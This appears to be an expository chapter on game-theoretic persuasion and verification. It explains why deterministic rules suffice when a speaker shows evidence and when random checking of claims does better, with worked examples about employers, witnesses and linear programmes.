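- In any persuasion problem, finite or infinite, and for any margin ε > 0, some deterministic rule has a mistake probability less than ε above the lowest level that rules of any kind, random or not, can reach or approach.

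### Why a coin toss does not help

Suppose the listener accepts a certain statement with probability 0.4. The speaker relies on it in accept states with a total probability of 0.2 and in reject states with a total probability of 0.3. The listener wrongly rejects it 60 percent of the time in the accept states and wrongly accepts it 40 percent of the time in the reject states, so the statement adds 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.24 to his probability of making a mistake. Always rejecting it would add only 0.20, while always accepting it would add 0.30.

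For any acceptance probability q, the statement adds

0.2(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.2 + 0.1q.

The expected loss is linear in q, the probability that the listener accepts, so it is lowest at q = 0 or q = 1. Unequal losses can change which of these is better, but randomizing still does not help. If a wrongful rejection is twice as bad as a wrongful acceptance, the expected loss becomes 0.4(1 − q) + 0.3q, and the listener should always accept.

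Speakers may switch from other evidence to the statement if the listener accepts it more often, or from the statement to other evidence if he accepts it less often. The calculation assumes that the same speakers rely on the statement when q changes, so the proof has to allow for switching.

### Removing the lotteries one at a time

Suppose an optimal rule uses some acceptance probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, and let α₁ be the lowest of them. Let α₂ be the next higher acceptance probability the rule uses, or 1 if there is none. Let T be the set of statements that the listener accepts with probability α₁, and Y the set of states in which α₁ is the highest acceptance probability the speaker can obtain.

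1. If the accept states in Y are at least as probable as the reject states in Y, raise every statement in T to α₂. All speakers in Y now win with probability α₂. Any other speaker who has a statement in T already had a chance of at least α₂, so her chance does not change. The listener gains at least as much in the accept states as he loses in the reject states.
2. If the reject states in Y are more probable, lower every statement in T to 0. The speakers in Y have nothing better to show, so they now always lose. Again, no other speaker's chance changes. The listener gains more in the reject states than he loses in the accept states.

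Either change leaves one fewer value between 0 and 1 and does not increase the mistake probability. With finitely many states, an optimal rule exists, and it needs no more persuasive statements than there are states, because each speaker uses only one statement and the listener can reject any that nobody relies on. Repeating the step therefore eventually removes every value between 0 and 1.

If an employer accepts three kinds of evidence with different probabilities, applicants show whichever kind gives them the best chance.

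| Evidence | Chance of acceptance | Probability of a deserving applicant relying on it | Probability of an undeserving applicant relying on it | Contribution to mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.140 |
| Reference | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.175 |
| Work sample | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.140 |

The listener's mistake probability starts at 0.455. Certificates have the lowest chance of acceptance, and most applicants who rely on them deserve the job, so he raises that chance to 0.5, which lowers his mistake probability to 0.44. Certificates and references now have the same chance of acceptance. Applicants who rely on either are more often undeserving than deserving (the joint probabilities are 0.35 and 0.25), so he rejects both kinds of evidence, which lowers his mistake probability to 0.39. Finally, he raises the chance of acceptance for work samples from 0.8 to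 1, because most applicants who rely on them deserve the job. He now accepts only work samples, and his mistake probability is 0.35.

These steps turn a random rule into a deterministic one that is at least as good, but not always into the best one. For example, if none of the applicants who relied on a reference also has a certificate, the employer could reduce his mistake probability to 0.30 by accepting certificates as well as work samples.

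Hoefer and colleagues give a similar proof that starts from the highest acceptance probability instead of the lowest. If the speakers who rely on statements accepted with that probability are at least as likely to deserve acceptance as not, the listener raises the probability to 1. Otherwise, he lowers it to the second-highest value, combines the two groups of statements, and repeats the step. For the employer, both procedures end with the same rule.

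### A shorter proof with one random threshold

Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2021), in *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification*, use another argument for a related problem, in which people report their type and each type can imitate only certain others. The same idea works in the showing model.

Suppose the listener draws a single number r, uniformly between 0 and 1, and accepts a statement s if f(s) is at least r, instead of holding a separate lottery for each statement. A speaker in state x wins if f(s) is at least r for her best statement, which happens with probability α(x), as under the original rule. Once r is drawn, the listener is following a deterministic rule. The random rule's mistake probability is therefore an average of the mistake probabilities of these deterministic rules, so at least one of them makes mistakes with no higher probability.

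For the employer who began with chances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the draw selects one of four deterministic rules:

| Threshold r | Probability | Evidence that wins acceptance | Mistake probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.2 | 0.2 | All three kinds | 0.45 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.3 | References and work samples | 0.50 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.3 | Work samples only | 0.35 |
| Above 0.8 | 0.2 | None | 0.55 |

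The weighted average is 0.455, which is the mistake probability of the original rule. The listener is less likely to make a mistake if he skips the draw and always uses the rule that accepts only work samples.

For the same reason, uncertainty about the verdict does not help the listener get more information from the speaker. The statement with the highest f(s) is her best choice whatever the value of r, so she would show the same evidence if he told her r in advance.

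Both proofs depend on the decision being yes or no. With three outcomes, the speaker can be indifferent between the middle one and a lottery over the best and the worst, and Zhang and colleagues give an example in which such a lottery beats every deterministic rule. *Credibility and determinism in a game of persuasion* (Sher, 2011) identifies a concavity condition under which randomisation still has no value when there are more than two actions. *Mechanisms with Evidence* (Ben‐Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2019) shows that randomisation also has no value in a class of problems with several informed agents.

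### Infinitely many states

The second part of the theorem needs a margin because an infinite problem may have no best rule. Suppose a deserving speaker appears with probability 1/2 and can show any one of infinitely many certificates, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. For each certificate there is also an undeserving speaker who has only that one, and these speakers appear with probabilities 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on.

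The listener errs with probability 1/4 if he accepts only the first certificate, 1/8 if he accepts only the second, and 1/1024 if he accepts only the ninth. He can always lower this probability by choosing a higher-numbered certificate, but he can never reduce it to zero, because every certificate has an undeserving holder and rejecting them all would turn away the deserving speaker.

To prove this part, Glazer and Rubinstein start with a rule whose mistake probability is within ε/2 of the lowest level that rules can approach. They round each acceptance probability down to a multiple of 1/n, where 1/n is less than ε/2. If ε is 0.01, they could round down to multiples of 0.001, so 0.7368 would become 0.736. No speaker's chance of acceptance falls by more than 1/n, so the mistake probability rises by at most 1/n. The new rule has only finitely many acceptance probabilities, so they can then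 use the step-by-step argument to remove those between 0 and 1.

### Choosing where to make mistakes

Since some deterministic rule is optimal in a finite problem, the listener can look for the best rule by deciding in which states to err. Glazer and Rubinstein express this as a *0–1 problem*. For each state x, choose μ(x) to be 0 or 1 so as to

minimise Σ p(x) · μ(x),

subject to μ(x) + Σ μ(t) ≥ 1 for every minimal L, where x is the accept state and the second sum runs over the reject states t.

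An L is minimal if removing any one of its reject states would leave the deserving speaker with a piece of evidence that no speaker in the remaining reject states could show.

By the L-principle, every deterministic rule satisfies these constraints. Glazer and Rubinstein show the converse, that any solution to the 0–1 problem corresponds to a rule. Under this rule, the listener accepts a statement if it is available in some accept state with μ = 0 and every reject state in which it is available has μ = 1.

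Under this rule, the listener makes no mistakes except those in the solution. He never accepts in a reject state with μ = 0, because none of the statements he accepts is available there. He also never rejects in an accept state with μ = 0. If he did, each statement available in that state would also be available in some reject state with μ = 0. The accept state and those reject states would then contain an L with no mistakes, which the constraints rule out.

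In the five-fact example, the speaker deserves acceptance only if a majority of the facts support her, and she can show at most two supporting facts. A speaker with exactly two supporting facts can show only one pair, so each pair the listener accepts lets in exactly one undeserving speaker. A speaker with exactly three supporting facts can show any of three pairs, and the listener wrongly rejects her unless he accepts at least one of them. He therefore wants a small collection of pairs that includes at least one from every set of three facts.

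| Pairs the listener accepts | Wrongful acceptances | Wrongful rejections | Mistake probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 10 | 0 | 10/32 |
| Neighbours in a row: 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5 | 4 | 1 | 5/32 |
| Neighbours in a circle: the same four and 5–1 | 5 | 0 | 5/32 |
| Members of the same group: 1–2, 1–3, 2–3, 4–5 | 4 | 0 | 4/32 |

Joining the ends of the row into a circle corrects the row's one wrongful rejection, but it wrongly accepts the speaker who has only facts 1 and 5. The grouping avoids both mistakes. It solves the 0–1 problem because it makes four mistakes in total, the fewest possible given the count of overlapping Ls.

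Larger problems can be much harder. If a deserving speaker has ten pieces of evidence, and each is also held by three undeserving speakers who have none of her other evidence, then that one deserving speaker belongs to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 minimal Ls. Hoefer and colleagues avoid listing them by using one yes-or-no variable for each statement and one for each state, with one constraint per state. Even so, Sher proved that finding the best deterministic rule is *NP-hard*, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

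Finding a nearly optimal rule can also be hard. Either always accepting or always rejecting is right at least half the time, so the better of the two is right at least half as often as the best rule. Hoefer and colleagues proved that guaranteeing any fixed improvement on that factor of two is NP-hard in general. When each speaker has at most two pieces of evidence, as in the showing model with two aspects, they give a fast algorithm that comes within a factor of 1.1 of the best rule. If the best rule is right 90 percent of the time, the algorithm finds one that is right at least about 82 percent of the time.

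### A random verdict and a random question

The theorem covers lotteries over the verdict but not lotteries over the question, which the checking model allows.

In the five-fact example, suppose the listener accepts any two supporting facts with probability 1/3. The ten speakers with exactly two supporting facts and the 16 deserving speakers then each win a third of the time. On average, the listener wrongly accepts or rejects 10 × 1/3 + 16 × 2/3 = 14 of the 32 speakers, so the probability of a mistake is 14/32. If he always accepts any two supporting facts, the probability is 10/32.

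Now suppose the listener asks the speaker to name three supporting facts and then picks two of them at random for her to prove. A deserving speaker always succeeds. A speaker with only two supporting facts has to invent a third, so she succeeds only if he picks the two real ones, which again has probability 1/3. But his mistake probability is only 10/96, or about 0.104, compared with 0.125 for the best deterministic rule in the showing model.

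A random verdict cannot separate the two speakers because they can show the listener the same pair. If the listener instead picks a pair at random from the speaker's claim and asks her to prove it, he can separate them, because the deserving speaker can prove any of the three pairs while the undeserving speaker can prove only one.

The listener's mistake probability also depends on when the speaker learns the result of a lottery. Suppose the listener draws lots to divide the five facts into a group of three and a group of two. If he tells the speaker the groups before she chooses her evidence, his mistake probability is still 4/32, or 0.125. If he reveals them only after she has shown two facts, any pair she picks has a 40 percent chance of being in the same group. The secret draw then amounts to a random verdict, and his mistake probability rises to 0.425.

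Sher points out that every optimal deterministic rule in this example treats some pairs of facts differently even though they are equally good evidence. He suggests that such arbitrary categories can be an imperfect substitute for random questions. With random questions, the listener can treat all the facts alike and make fewer mistakes.

Glazer and Rubinstein describe the random question as a way to verify what the speaker says. She has to make a claim about more facts than the listener will check, and because he might check any of them, the whole claim is informative. Glazer and Rubinstein add that a random verdict would be useless in the checking model, as it is in the showing model.

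Sher relates the two models exactly through a linear programme. Its solution is the best rule when the listener can ask random questions. With the added requirement that the listener's requests involve no chance, the solution is the best rule when the speaker simply shows her evidence.

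## When unpredictable checking beats any fixed rule

A listener learns something from a speaker's claim only if the speaker risks exposure when it is false. Suppose a hiring manager always calls the first of an applicant's two former employers. The applicant has to describe the first job accurately, but she can say anything about the second, so the manager learns nothing from her account of it. If she cannot tell which employer he will call, she risks losing the position by lying about either job.

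Sher makes the same point about questions in general. If the speaker can predict a question, the listener doesn't need to ask it, because the speaker knows from the start that she will have to answer it.

The simplest unpredictable rule is the *fair random rule*, which extends the earlier coin rule to any number of aspects. The speaker describes all n aspects. If her description would not justify acceptance, the listener rejects her request. Otherwise he checks one aspect, chosen with probability 1/n, and accepts if its value is as she described.

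Under this rule, a deserving speaker always wins by telling the truth, while an undeserving speaker must lie about at least one aspect. Let d(x) be the smallest number of aspects she must misreport in state x to describe an accept state. The listener overlooks her lies with probability 1 − d(x)/n, so

mistake probability = Σ p(x) · (1 − d(x)/n), summed over the reject states x.

With two aspects, she wins half the time if one lie is enough and never wins if she needs two.

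The fair random rule favors speakers because all its mistakes are wrongful acceptances. In the earlier example with 25 states and two equally good rules, the speaker wins almost twice as often under this rule as under the other, where the listener accepts only if she shows him a 5.

The fair random rule can do worse than a fixed threshold. In the unit-square example, every undeserving speaker can qualify with a single lie, by claiming a perfect score on one task. These speakers fill half the square and win half the time, so the mistake probability is 1/4, compared with 1/6 for the threshold of 2/3.

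### Two witnesses who must disagree

Random checking does much better when the judge wants to release a suspect only if two testimonies differ. Suppose each witness gives one of I versions of events and all I² combinations are equally likely. One testimony alone doesn't help the judge, because whatever the first witness says, the second says something different with probability (I − 1)/I.

Under the fair random rule, the suspect's lawyer tells the judge which version each witness gives, and the judge tosses a coin to decide which witness to investigate. If the testimonies differ, the lawyer tells the truth and wins. If both witnesses give version 3, the lawyer must misreport one of them, and the judge discovers the lie half the time. The testimonies agree in I states, so the judge makes I/2 mistakes.

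The lawyer must not learn the result of the toss before speaking. If he did, he could tell the truth about the witness the judge will check, lie about the other one and win every time. The judge would then make I mistakes, as many as if he released everyone without investigating.

A judge with a fixed rule makes at least I − 1 mistakes. If he errs in every state where the testimonies agree, he makes at least I. Otherwise, he rightly refuses in some state (i, i), where both witnesses give version i. For any other version j, the states (i, j), (i, i) and (j, j) form an L, so by the L-principle he must err in at least one of them. He is right in (i, i), so he errs in (i, j) or (j, j). Each of the I − 1 other versions gives a separate pair of states, and each pair contains a mistake.

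The judge makes exactly I − 1 mistakes if he frees any suspect who can prove that either witness gave a version other than version 1. If the witnesses disagree, at least one of them gave another version, so a deserving suspect always goes free. The judge is also right when both witnesses give version 1, but he is wrong when they agree on any of the other I − 1 versions.

| Versions | Mistakes if he releases everyone | Mistakes under the best fixed rule | Mistakes under the fair random rule | Mistake probability, fixed | Mistake probability, random |
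|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.222 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.188 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 5 | 0.090 | 0.050 |

However many versions there are, the best fixed rule prevents only one of the mistakes the judge would make by releasing everyone, while using the coin flip prevents half of them.

No rule of any kind makes fewer than I/2 mistakes. If I is even, put the versions into pairs, such as 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. Each pair gives an L, such as (1, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and no two of these Ls share a state, so there are at least I/2 mistakes. If I is odd, three versions are left over after pairing the rest. Call them 1, 2 and 3. They give three overlapping Ls:

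- μ(1, 2) + μ(1, 1) + μ(2, 2) ≥ 1
- μ(1, 3) + μ(1, 1) + μ(3, 3) ≥ 1
- μ(2, 3) + μ(2, 2) + μ(3, 3) ≥ 1

No state appears more than twice in these lines, so twice the total for the six states is at least 3, and the total is at least 1.5. Together with the pairs, this again gives I/2.

### Two witnesses who must agree

Now suppose the judge wants to release the suspect only if the testimonies are the same. With two versions, this is the earlier problem with the second witness's versions renamed, and the coin and the best fixed rule again both give one mistake. With three or more versions, the judge can do no better than refuse everyone, which is a mistake in the I states where the witnesses agree.

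The proof for three versions divided the nine states into three separate Ls. A similar construction works for any larger number I of versions. Each version i below I gives an L made up of (i, i), (i + 1, i) and (i, i + 1), and the last L is made up of (I, I), (1, I) and (I, 1). These I Ls share no states, so every rule makes at least I mistakes.

The fair random rule can be far worse than that. The suspect is undeserving in I(I − 1) states, and the lawyer can always reach a favourable claim with one lie. The rule stops half of these lies, so the judge makes I(I − 1)/2 mistakes. This rule is useful when few suspects need to lie, but with ten versions 90 percent of them do, and the judge makes 45 mistakes, compared with 10 if he refuses everyone.

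In problems with two aspects, the listener can keep the probability of error to at most 1/3 by using the better of these two rules. Rejecting everyone errs with probability δ, the probability of an accept state, and the fair random rule errs with probability at most (1 − δ)/2. The smaller of these is at most 1/3, because (1 − δ)/2 is below 1/3 whenever δ is above 1/3.

Fixed rules do not offer the same guarantee. Suppose the judge is again looking for a disagreement between two witnesses who can each give four versions, but each of the four states where they agree has probability 4/28 and each of the other twelve has probability 1/28. His best fixed rule is to accept two of the versions from either witness. He errs in two states where they agree and two where they differ, so his mistake probability is 10/28, or about 0.36. With the coin, it is 8/28, or about 0.29.

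The guarantee is also weaker when there are more aspects. A speaker who needs only one lie gets past a check of one random aspect out of n with probability (n − 1)/n, so the same argument limits the listener's mistake probability to at most (n − 1)/(2n − 1), which is 2/5 for three aspects and 9/19 for ten. A listener who can check nothing can keep it to 1/2 by either accepting or rejecting everyone.

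### Naming two good jobs

In the majority-of-three example, an employer wants to hire an applicant who did well in at least two of three jobs. Under his best fixed rule, he makes a mistake with probability 1/4. He can lower this to 3/16 by asking the applicant to name two jobs in which she did well, calling one of those two former employers at random, and hiring her if the reference is good.

An applicant with at least two good records names two of them and always gets the position. An applicant with no good record never gets it. An applicant with a single good record names that job and one other, and gets the position half the time. Three of the eight states are of this last kind, so the employer makes 1.5 mistakes on average across the eight, an error probability of 1.5/8 = 3/16.

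No rule can bring the expected number of mistakes below 1.5. Each applicant who did well in exactly two jobs forms an L with the two applicants who did well in only one of those jobs. By the L-principle, the mistake probabilities in each of these three Ls add up to at least one, even if the employer checks at random, so the sum over all three is at least 3. That sum counts each applicant with two good records once and each applicant with one good record twice, so it is at most twice the expected number of mistakes, which must therefore be at least 1.5. A fixed rule makes a whole number of mistakes, so it makes at least two.

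How many jobs she should name is a separate choice. Ball and Gao (2025), in *Checking Cheap Talk*, study a seller who knows which of a product's attributes are good and a buyer who can inspect only one. In the outcomes they analyse, the seller names the k best attributes, and the buyer inspects one of those at random and buys if it is good. A product with j good attributes then sells with probability j/k, or with certainty if j is at least k. Applied to the job applicant, this gives the following chances of being hired:

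| Jobs she names | No good record | One | Two | Three | Mistake probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/8 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 3/16 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/4 |

If she names one job, she chooses her own reference, and anyone with even one good reference gets hired. If she names all three, she tells the employer nothing, and the employer calls a reference at random. Naming two works best because she needs two good records.

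The fair random rule would be a poor choice here. If applicants describe all three jobs and the employer is equally likely to check each one, an applicant with one good record can claim a second and admit that the third is bad. Only one of her three statements is false, so she succeeds two thirds of the time. Even an applicant with no good record succeeds a third of the time. The employer's mistake probability is 7/24, higher than the 1/4 under a fixed rule, because he wastes a third of his checks on a record that the applicant has already admitted is bad.

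In Sher's example with three aspects, the listener should accept only if the number of good aspects is even. Every part of the claim is worth checking, because changing any one aspect changes the right decision. The fair random rule is optimal, with a mistake probability of 1/3. The best fixed rule is to accept anyone who can show a bad aspect. It wrongly accepts in three of the eight states, those with exactly one good aspect, so its mistake probability is 3/8.

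Ball and Gao also prove a general limit on how sharply a listener can distinguish better speakers from slightly worse ones. Let q(j) be the average chance of acceptance for speakers with j good aspects. Then

q(j − 1) ≥ ((j − 1)/j) · q(j).

The proof, like that of the L-principle, uses imitation. Suppose a speaker has j good aspects. Another speaker who is identical except that one of those aspects is bad can make the same claim, and the listener sees a difference only if he checks that aspect. There are j such imitators, one for each good aspect, and the listener checks at most one aspect, so on average the imitators keep at least (j − 1)/j of the original speaker's chance of persuading him.

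This limit gives a second way to derive 3/16. It implies that q(1) is at least q(2)/2. The employer makes 3q(1) mistakes in the states with one good record and 3(1 − q(2)) in those with two. The total is at least 3 − 1.5q(2), which is at least 1.5 because q(2) is at most 1. Dividing 1.5 by the eight possible states gives 3/16.

The same approach works with more aspects. If at least three of five must be good and the listener can check only one, he should ask the speaker to name three and check one of them at random. His mistake probability is then 25/96, or about 0.26, and the limit implies that no rule can make it lower. If he always checked the first aspect, the probability would be 10/32, or about 0.31.

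### When a fixed rule is still optimal

For some problems with two aspects, random checks bring no improvement. Glazer and Rubinstein proved this for aspects that are independent and uniform on 0 to 1, provided that the problem meets two conditions:

- The accept set is *monotone*, meaning that a higher value in either aspect never makes a deserving speaker undeserving.
- The reject set is closed, non-empty and *convex*, meaning that every point on a straight line between two reject states is also a reject state.

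Under these conditions, the listener has an optimal rule with one threshold for each aspect, and he accepts if the speaker can show that one aspect reaches its threshold. The unit-square example meets both conditions, apart from the boundary line, which has no area. So does any version of it in which the two scores must add up to at least c. The best threshold is then 2c/3, which reaches 1 when c is 1.5. If c is 1.5 or higher, the listener should reject everyone.

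The proof relies on convexity to fit Ls together. Among speakers whose first aspect is exactly at its best threshold z₁ and whose second aspect is below its threshold z₂, half deserve acceptance. The boundary between accept and reject states therefore passes through (z₁, z₂/2) and, by the same reasoning, through (z₁/2, z₂). As in the unit square, the listener's mistakes fill three regions, and shifted copies of these regions provide the other states of each L.

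The proof works only if the copies do not overlap. Between z₁/2 and z₁, the boundary falls by z₂/2. If the reject set is convex, the boundary never gets flatter to the right, so it falls by at least as much over any later stretch of the same width. That leaves just enough room for the copies, so the Ls are separate and every rule's mistake probability is at least the area of the three regions.

Convexity fails when the listener values balance, so that two lopsided speakers are undeserving but a speaker halfway between them deserves acceptance. Glazer and Rubinstein give an example in which both aspects take whole-number values from 1 to 5 and all 25 states are equally likely. The request deserves acceptance if both values are at least 2 and at least one is greater than 2. The states (1, 5) and (5, 1) are therefore reject states, but (3, 3), midway between them, is an accept state.

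There are ten reject states. In one of them, (1, 1), the speaker would have to lie about both aspects, so she never passes a random check. In the other nine, she needs only one lie and wins half the time. The fair random rule therefore makes 4.5 mistakes on average.

No rule makes fewer. Three separate Ls, with their corners at (4, 4), (2, 3) and (3, 2), account for at least three mistakes:

- (4, 4), (4, 1) and (1, 4)
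- (2, 3), (2, 1) and (1, 3)
- (3, 2), (3, 1) and (1, 2)

Three more Ls have their corners at (5, 5), (2, 5) and (5, 2). They overlap, because each pair shares one of the reject states (1, 5), (5, 1) and (2, 2). Like the three leftover versions in the witness example, they together account for at least 1.5 mistakes. A fixed rule must make a whole number of mistakes, so it makes at least five in total. The listener makes exactly five if he requires the first aspect to be at least 2 and ignores the second. His mistake probability is then 0.20, compared with 0.18 under the fair random rule.

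The gain is small, and a non-convex reject set does not guarantee one. For example, if the listener should accept a pair of scores in the unit square only when both are at least 1/2, the reject set is L-shaped, but the listener can already achieve the lowest possible mistake probability, 1/4, by rejecting everyone.

### The obvious question

Sher's result that showing is equivalent to checking without randomisation holds for any kind of evidence, including references, licences and bundles of facts. Asking questions therefore makes the listener better off than being shown evidence exactly when he can gain by choosing the questions at random.

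He also identified a condition, called *foresight*, under which the listener cannot gain. Call evidence *forged* if an undeserving speaker presents it. Foresight requires that every deserving speaker has some piece of evidence that is hardest to forge, in the sense that any undeserving speaker who can produce it can also produce everything else the deserving speaker has. In symbols, for each accept state x there is a statement m in σ(x) such that, for every reject state y,

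if m is in σ(y), then all of σ(x) is in σ(y).

Sher calls a request for this piece of evidence the obvious question. Any undeserving speaker who can answer it could also answer every other question about the same claim, so a different question might lead the listener to accept more undeserving speakers, but never fewer. The listener has no reason to choose his question at random, so the speaker can predict it. Under foresight, some fixed rule is therefore optimal even among rules that allow random questions.

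Foresight holds, for instance, if everyone agrees on how hard each kind of document is to fake, and anyone who can fake one kind can also fake all the easier ones. The listener's obvious choice is then to ask for the hardest-to-fake document that the speaker claims to have. If even that document is too easy to fake, he should reject her without asking for anything.

Problems in which the listener can check one of several aspects usually lack foresight. For example, if a deserving applicant has two good references, one undeserving applicant can match the first and another the second. Neither reference is harder to forge than the other, so the listener has no obvious one to check. Random checks can help in such cases, but don't always. On the grid where two values from 1 to 5 must add up to at least 7, foresight fails in the same way, yet the fixed rule "show me a 5" is still optimal.

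Foresight is weaker than normality, the condition Bull and Watson used. Under normality, a speaker in any state has one piece of evidence that proves as much as all her evidence together. Foresight requires such a piece only in accept states, and that piece need only be decisive against undeserving speakers.

Sher found that when foresight holds, the listener also has an optimal fixed rule that treats equivalent pieces of evidence alike. No optimal fixed rule does this in the five-fact example.

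## Computing the optimal checking rule

In the examples so far, proving a rule optimal meant finding a suitable collection of Ls by eye. For two aspects and finitely many states, Glazer and Rubinstein replace this search with a linear programme, which minimises a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities. Standard software solves large programmes of this kind quickly.

For each state x, let κ(x) be a proposed mistake probability. Choose these numbers to

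minimise Σ p(x) · κ(x), summed over all states x,

subject to κ(i, j) + κ(i, s) + κ(t, j) ≥ 1 for every L, and κ(x) ≥ 0 for every state x.

As before, (i, j) is the accept state in the L, and (i, s) and (t, j) are the reject states. The L-principle implies that any rule's mistake probabilities satisfy these constraints, so no rule does better than the programme's minimum.

The minimum could still be too low for any rule to reach, because the programme leaves out some of the ways speakers can imitate each other. Suppose (i, j), (i, s) and (t, j) all deserve acceptance. They do not form an L, so the constraints allow κ to be 0 in (i, j) and 1 in the other two states. No rule can produce those values, because if the listener always accepts the speaker in (i, j), a speaker in at least one of the other two states could make the same claim and sometimes win.

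### From a solution to a rule

Glazer and Rubinstein prove that the omission is harmless, because every solution to the programme gives the mistake probabilities of an actual rule. Under that rule, the listener rejects every unfavourable claim. For a favourable claim (i, j), a is the smallest κ among the reject states whose first value is i, and b is the smallest κ among those whose second value is j. If no reject state has first value i, a is 1, and if none has second value j, b is 1.

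- If κ(i, j) is positive, he rejects with probability κ(i, j), checks the first aspect with probability a and checks the second with probability b. These three numbers add up to 1, since otherwise a smaller κ(i, j) would also satisfy the constraints.
- If κ(i, j) is 0, then a + b is at least 1. He checks the first aspect with a probability of at most a and the second with a probability of at most b, choosing the two so that they add up to 1.

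When he checks an aspect, he accepts if it is as the speaker claimed.

An undeserving speaker in state (i, s) can win only with a favourable claim that is true about one aspect. If it is true about the first aspect, the listener checks that aspect with probability at most a, which is no more than κ(i, s). The same reasoning covers the second aspect. A deserving speaker can win with probability 1 − κ(i, j) by telling the truth. The listener's mistake probability is therefore at most κ in every state. Since no rule can go below the programme's minimum, it must equal κ in every state.

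The missing constraints would prevent deserving speakers from imitating other deserving speakers. The listener doesn't need them, because he makes fewer mistakes when such imitation improves a speaker's chance of persuading him.

### Two witnesses and three versions

In the example of the judge who wants to release a suspect only if two testimonies differ, the programme is small enough to solve by hand. Each witness gives one of three versions, and all nine combinations are equally likely. Let dᵢ be the value of κ in state (i, i), where both witnesses give version i. Each accept state (i, j) belongs to only one L, the set {(i, j), (i, i), (j, j)}, so the constraints are κ(i, j) + dᵢ + dⱼ ≥ 1.

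1. Suppose dᵢ + dⱼ is less than 1 for some pair of versions. Then κ(i, j) and κ(j, i) must both be positive to make up the difference. Raising dᵢ slightly allows an equal reduction in each of them, so the total falls. At the minimum, every pair must therefore satisfy dᵢ + dⱼ ≥ 1, and κ is 0 in all six accept states.
2. As before, adding the inequalities for the three pairs gives a total of at least 1.5.
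3. The total is exactly 1.5 only if each pair adds up to exactly 1, which requires d₁ = d₂ = d₃ = 1/2.

Now suppose the lawyer claims that the first witness gives version 1 and the second gives version 3. Then κ(1, 3) = 0, a = d₁ = 1/2 and b = d₃ = 1/2. The judge's two checking probabilities must add up to 1 and neither can exceed 1/2, so he must check each witness with probability 1/2. The same is true of every other favourable claim, so the solution is the fair random rule.

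If the probabilities change, the constraints stay the same and only the weights differ. Suppose the state in which both witnesses give version 1 has probability 3/11 and each of the other eight has probability 1/11. Using the coin now gives a mistake probability of 2.5/11, while setting d₁ = 0 and d₂ = d₃ = 1 gives 2/11, so the coin is no longer useful. For the claim (1, 3), a is 0 and b is 1, so the judge always checks the second witness. He releases the suspect whenever the lawyer can prove that either witness gave a version other than version 1.

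No rule gets below 2/11. The Ls with corners at (1, 2) and (1, 3) share the state (1, 1), but that state is probable enough to count 1/11 towards each. Finding the best way to divide the states' probabilities among the Ls is a second linear programme, called the dual, whose solution also describes how undeserving speakers could lie.

### Why a fair coin is enough

The two solutions above contain only the numbers 0, 1/2 and 1. Alon proved that with two aspects, the listener never needs any other values. The values of κ that satisfy the constraints form a solid with flat faces, usually in many dimensions, and a linear programme always has a best solution at one of the solid's corners. At every corner, each κ is 0, 1/2 or 1.

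At a corner, enough constraints hold as equations to determine every κ. If an accept state's κ is not 0 or 1, it equals 1 minus the sum of two reject states' κs, so we only need to find the κs of the reject states. Each remaining equation fixes one of these at 0 or 1, makes two of them equal, or makes two of them add up to 1.

Starting from any reject state, we can follow the equations from one state to the next. If they lead to a state with a value of 0 or 1, every value along the way is also 0 or 1. Otherwise they eventually return to a state y already visited. A loop that gave only κ(y) = κ(y) would leave the value undetermined, so the loop must give κ(y) = 1 − κ(y), and therefore κ(y) = 1/2. In the witness problem, d₁ = 1 − d₂, d₂ = 1 − d₃ and d₃ = 1 − d₁ together give d₁ = 1 − d₁, so d₁ = 1/2.

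The listener's rule takes its probabilities from κ, so a single toss of a fair coin provides all the randomness he needs. He can respond to a favourable claim in four ways:

- He rejects it outright.
- He tosses a coin, and either rejects it or checks one particular aspect.
- He tosses a coin to decide which of the two aspects to check.
- He checks one particular aspect for certain.

The listener may need to respond differently to different claims. Under "show me a 5", for example, he rejects some favourable claims outright and checks one particular aspect of the others. He never needs to accept a claim without checking it, and when he checks an aspect, he only needs to know whether the speaker told the truth about it. A deserving speaker cannot improve his chances by lying.

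### Rejecting a deserving speaker half the time

Glazer and Rubinstein conjectured that the value 1/2 would occur only in reject states, which would mean the listener never has to toss a coin to decide whether to accept a deserving speaker. Alon found a counterexample on a four-by-four grid.

Glazer and Rubinstein then constructed a problem in which every optimal rule rejects some deserving speaker half the time. The first aspect is a whole number from 1 to 8 and the second is one from 1 to 7, with all 56 states equally likely. If both values are 5 or lower, the request deserves acceptance unless they add up to 6. In the other states, it deserves acceptance only at (6, 6) and (6, 7).

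The part of the grid where both values are at most 5 is the two-witness problem with five versions and the second witness's versions renumbered. If the speaker claims an accept state there, the listener tosses a coin to decide which aspect to check. If she claims (6, 6) or (6, 7), he rejects her half the time and otherwise checks the first aspect.

| First aspect | Second aspect | States | Deserving? | Chance of acceptance | Number of mistakes |
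|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 1 to 5, sum not 6 | 20 | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| 1 to 5 | 1 to 5, sum 6 | 5 | No | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| 1 to 5 | 6 or 7 | 10 | No | 1/2 | 5 |
| 6 to 8 | 1 to 5 | 15 | No | 1/2 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 6 or 7 | 2 | Yes | 1/2 | 1 |
| 7 or 8 | 6 or 7 | 4 | No | 0 | 0 |

The total is 16 mistakes, and no rule makes fewer, because the grid contains 16 separate Ls.

The listener accepts a first value of 6 only half the time because of the five undeserving speakers in the states (6, 1) to (6, 5). They already win half the time by lying about their first value and hoping that he checks the second, so accepting a 6 half the time doesn't improve their chances. Accepting it more often would help two deserving speakers but also these five. If he instead used the other half of his checks on the second aspect, he would help the same two deserving speakers, but also four undeserving speakers who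 currently always lose.

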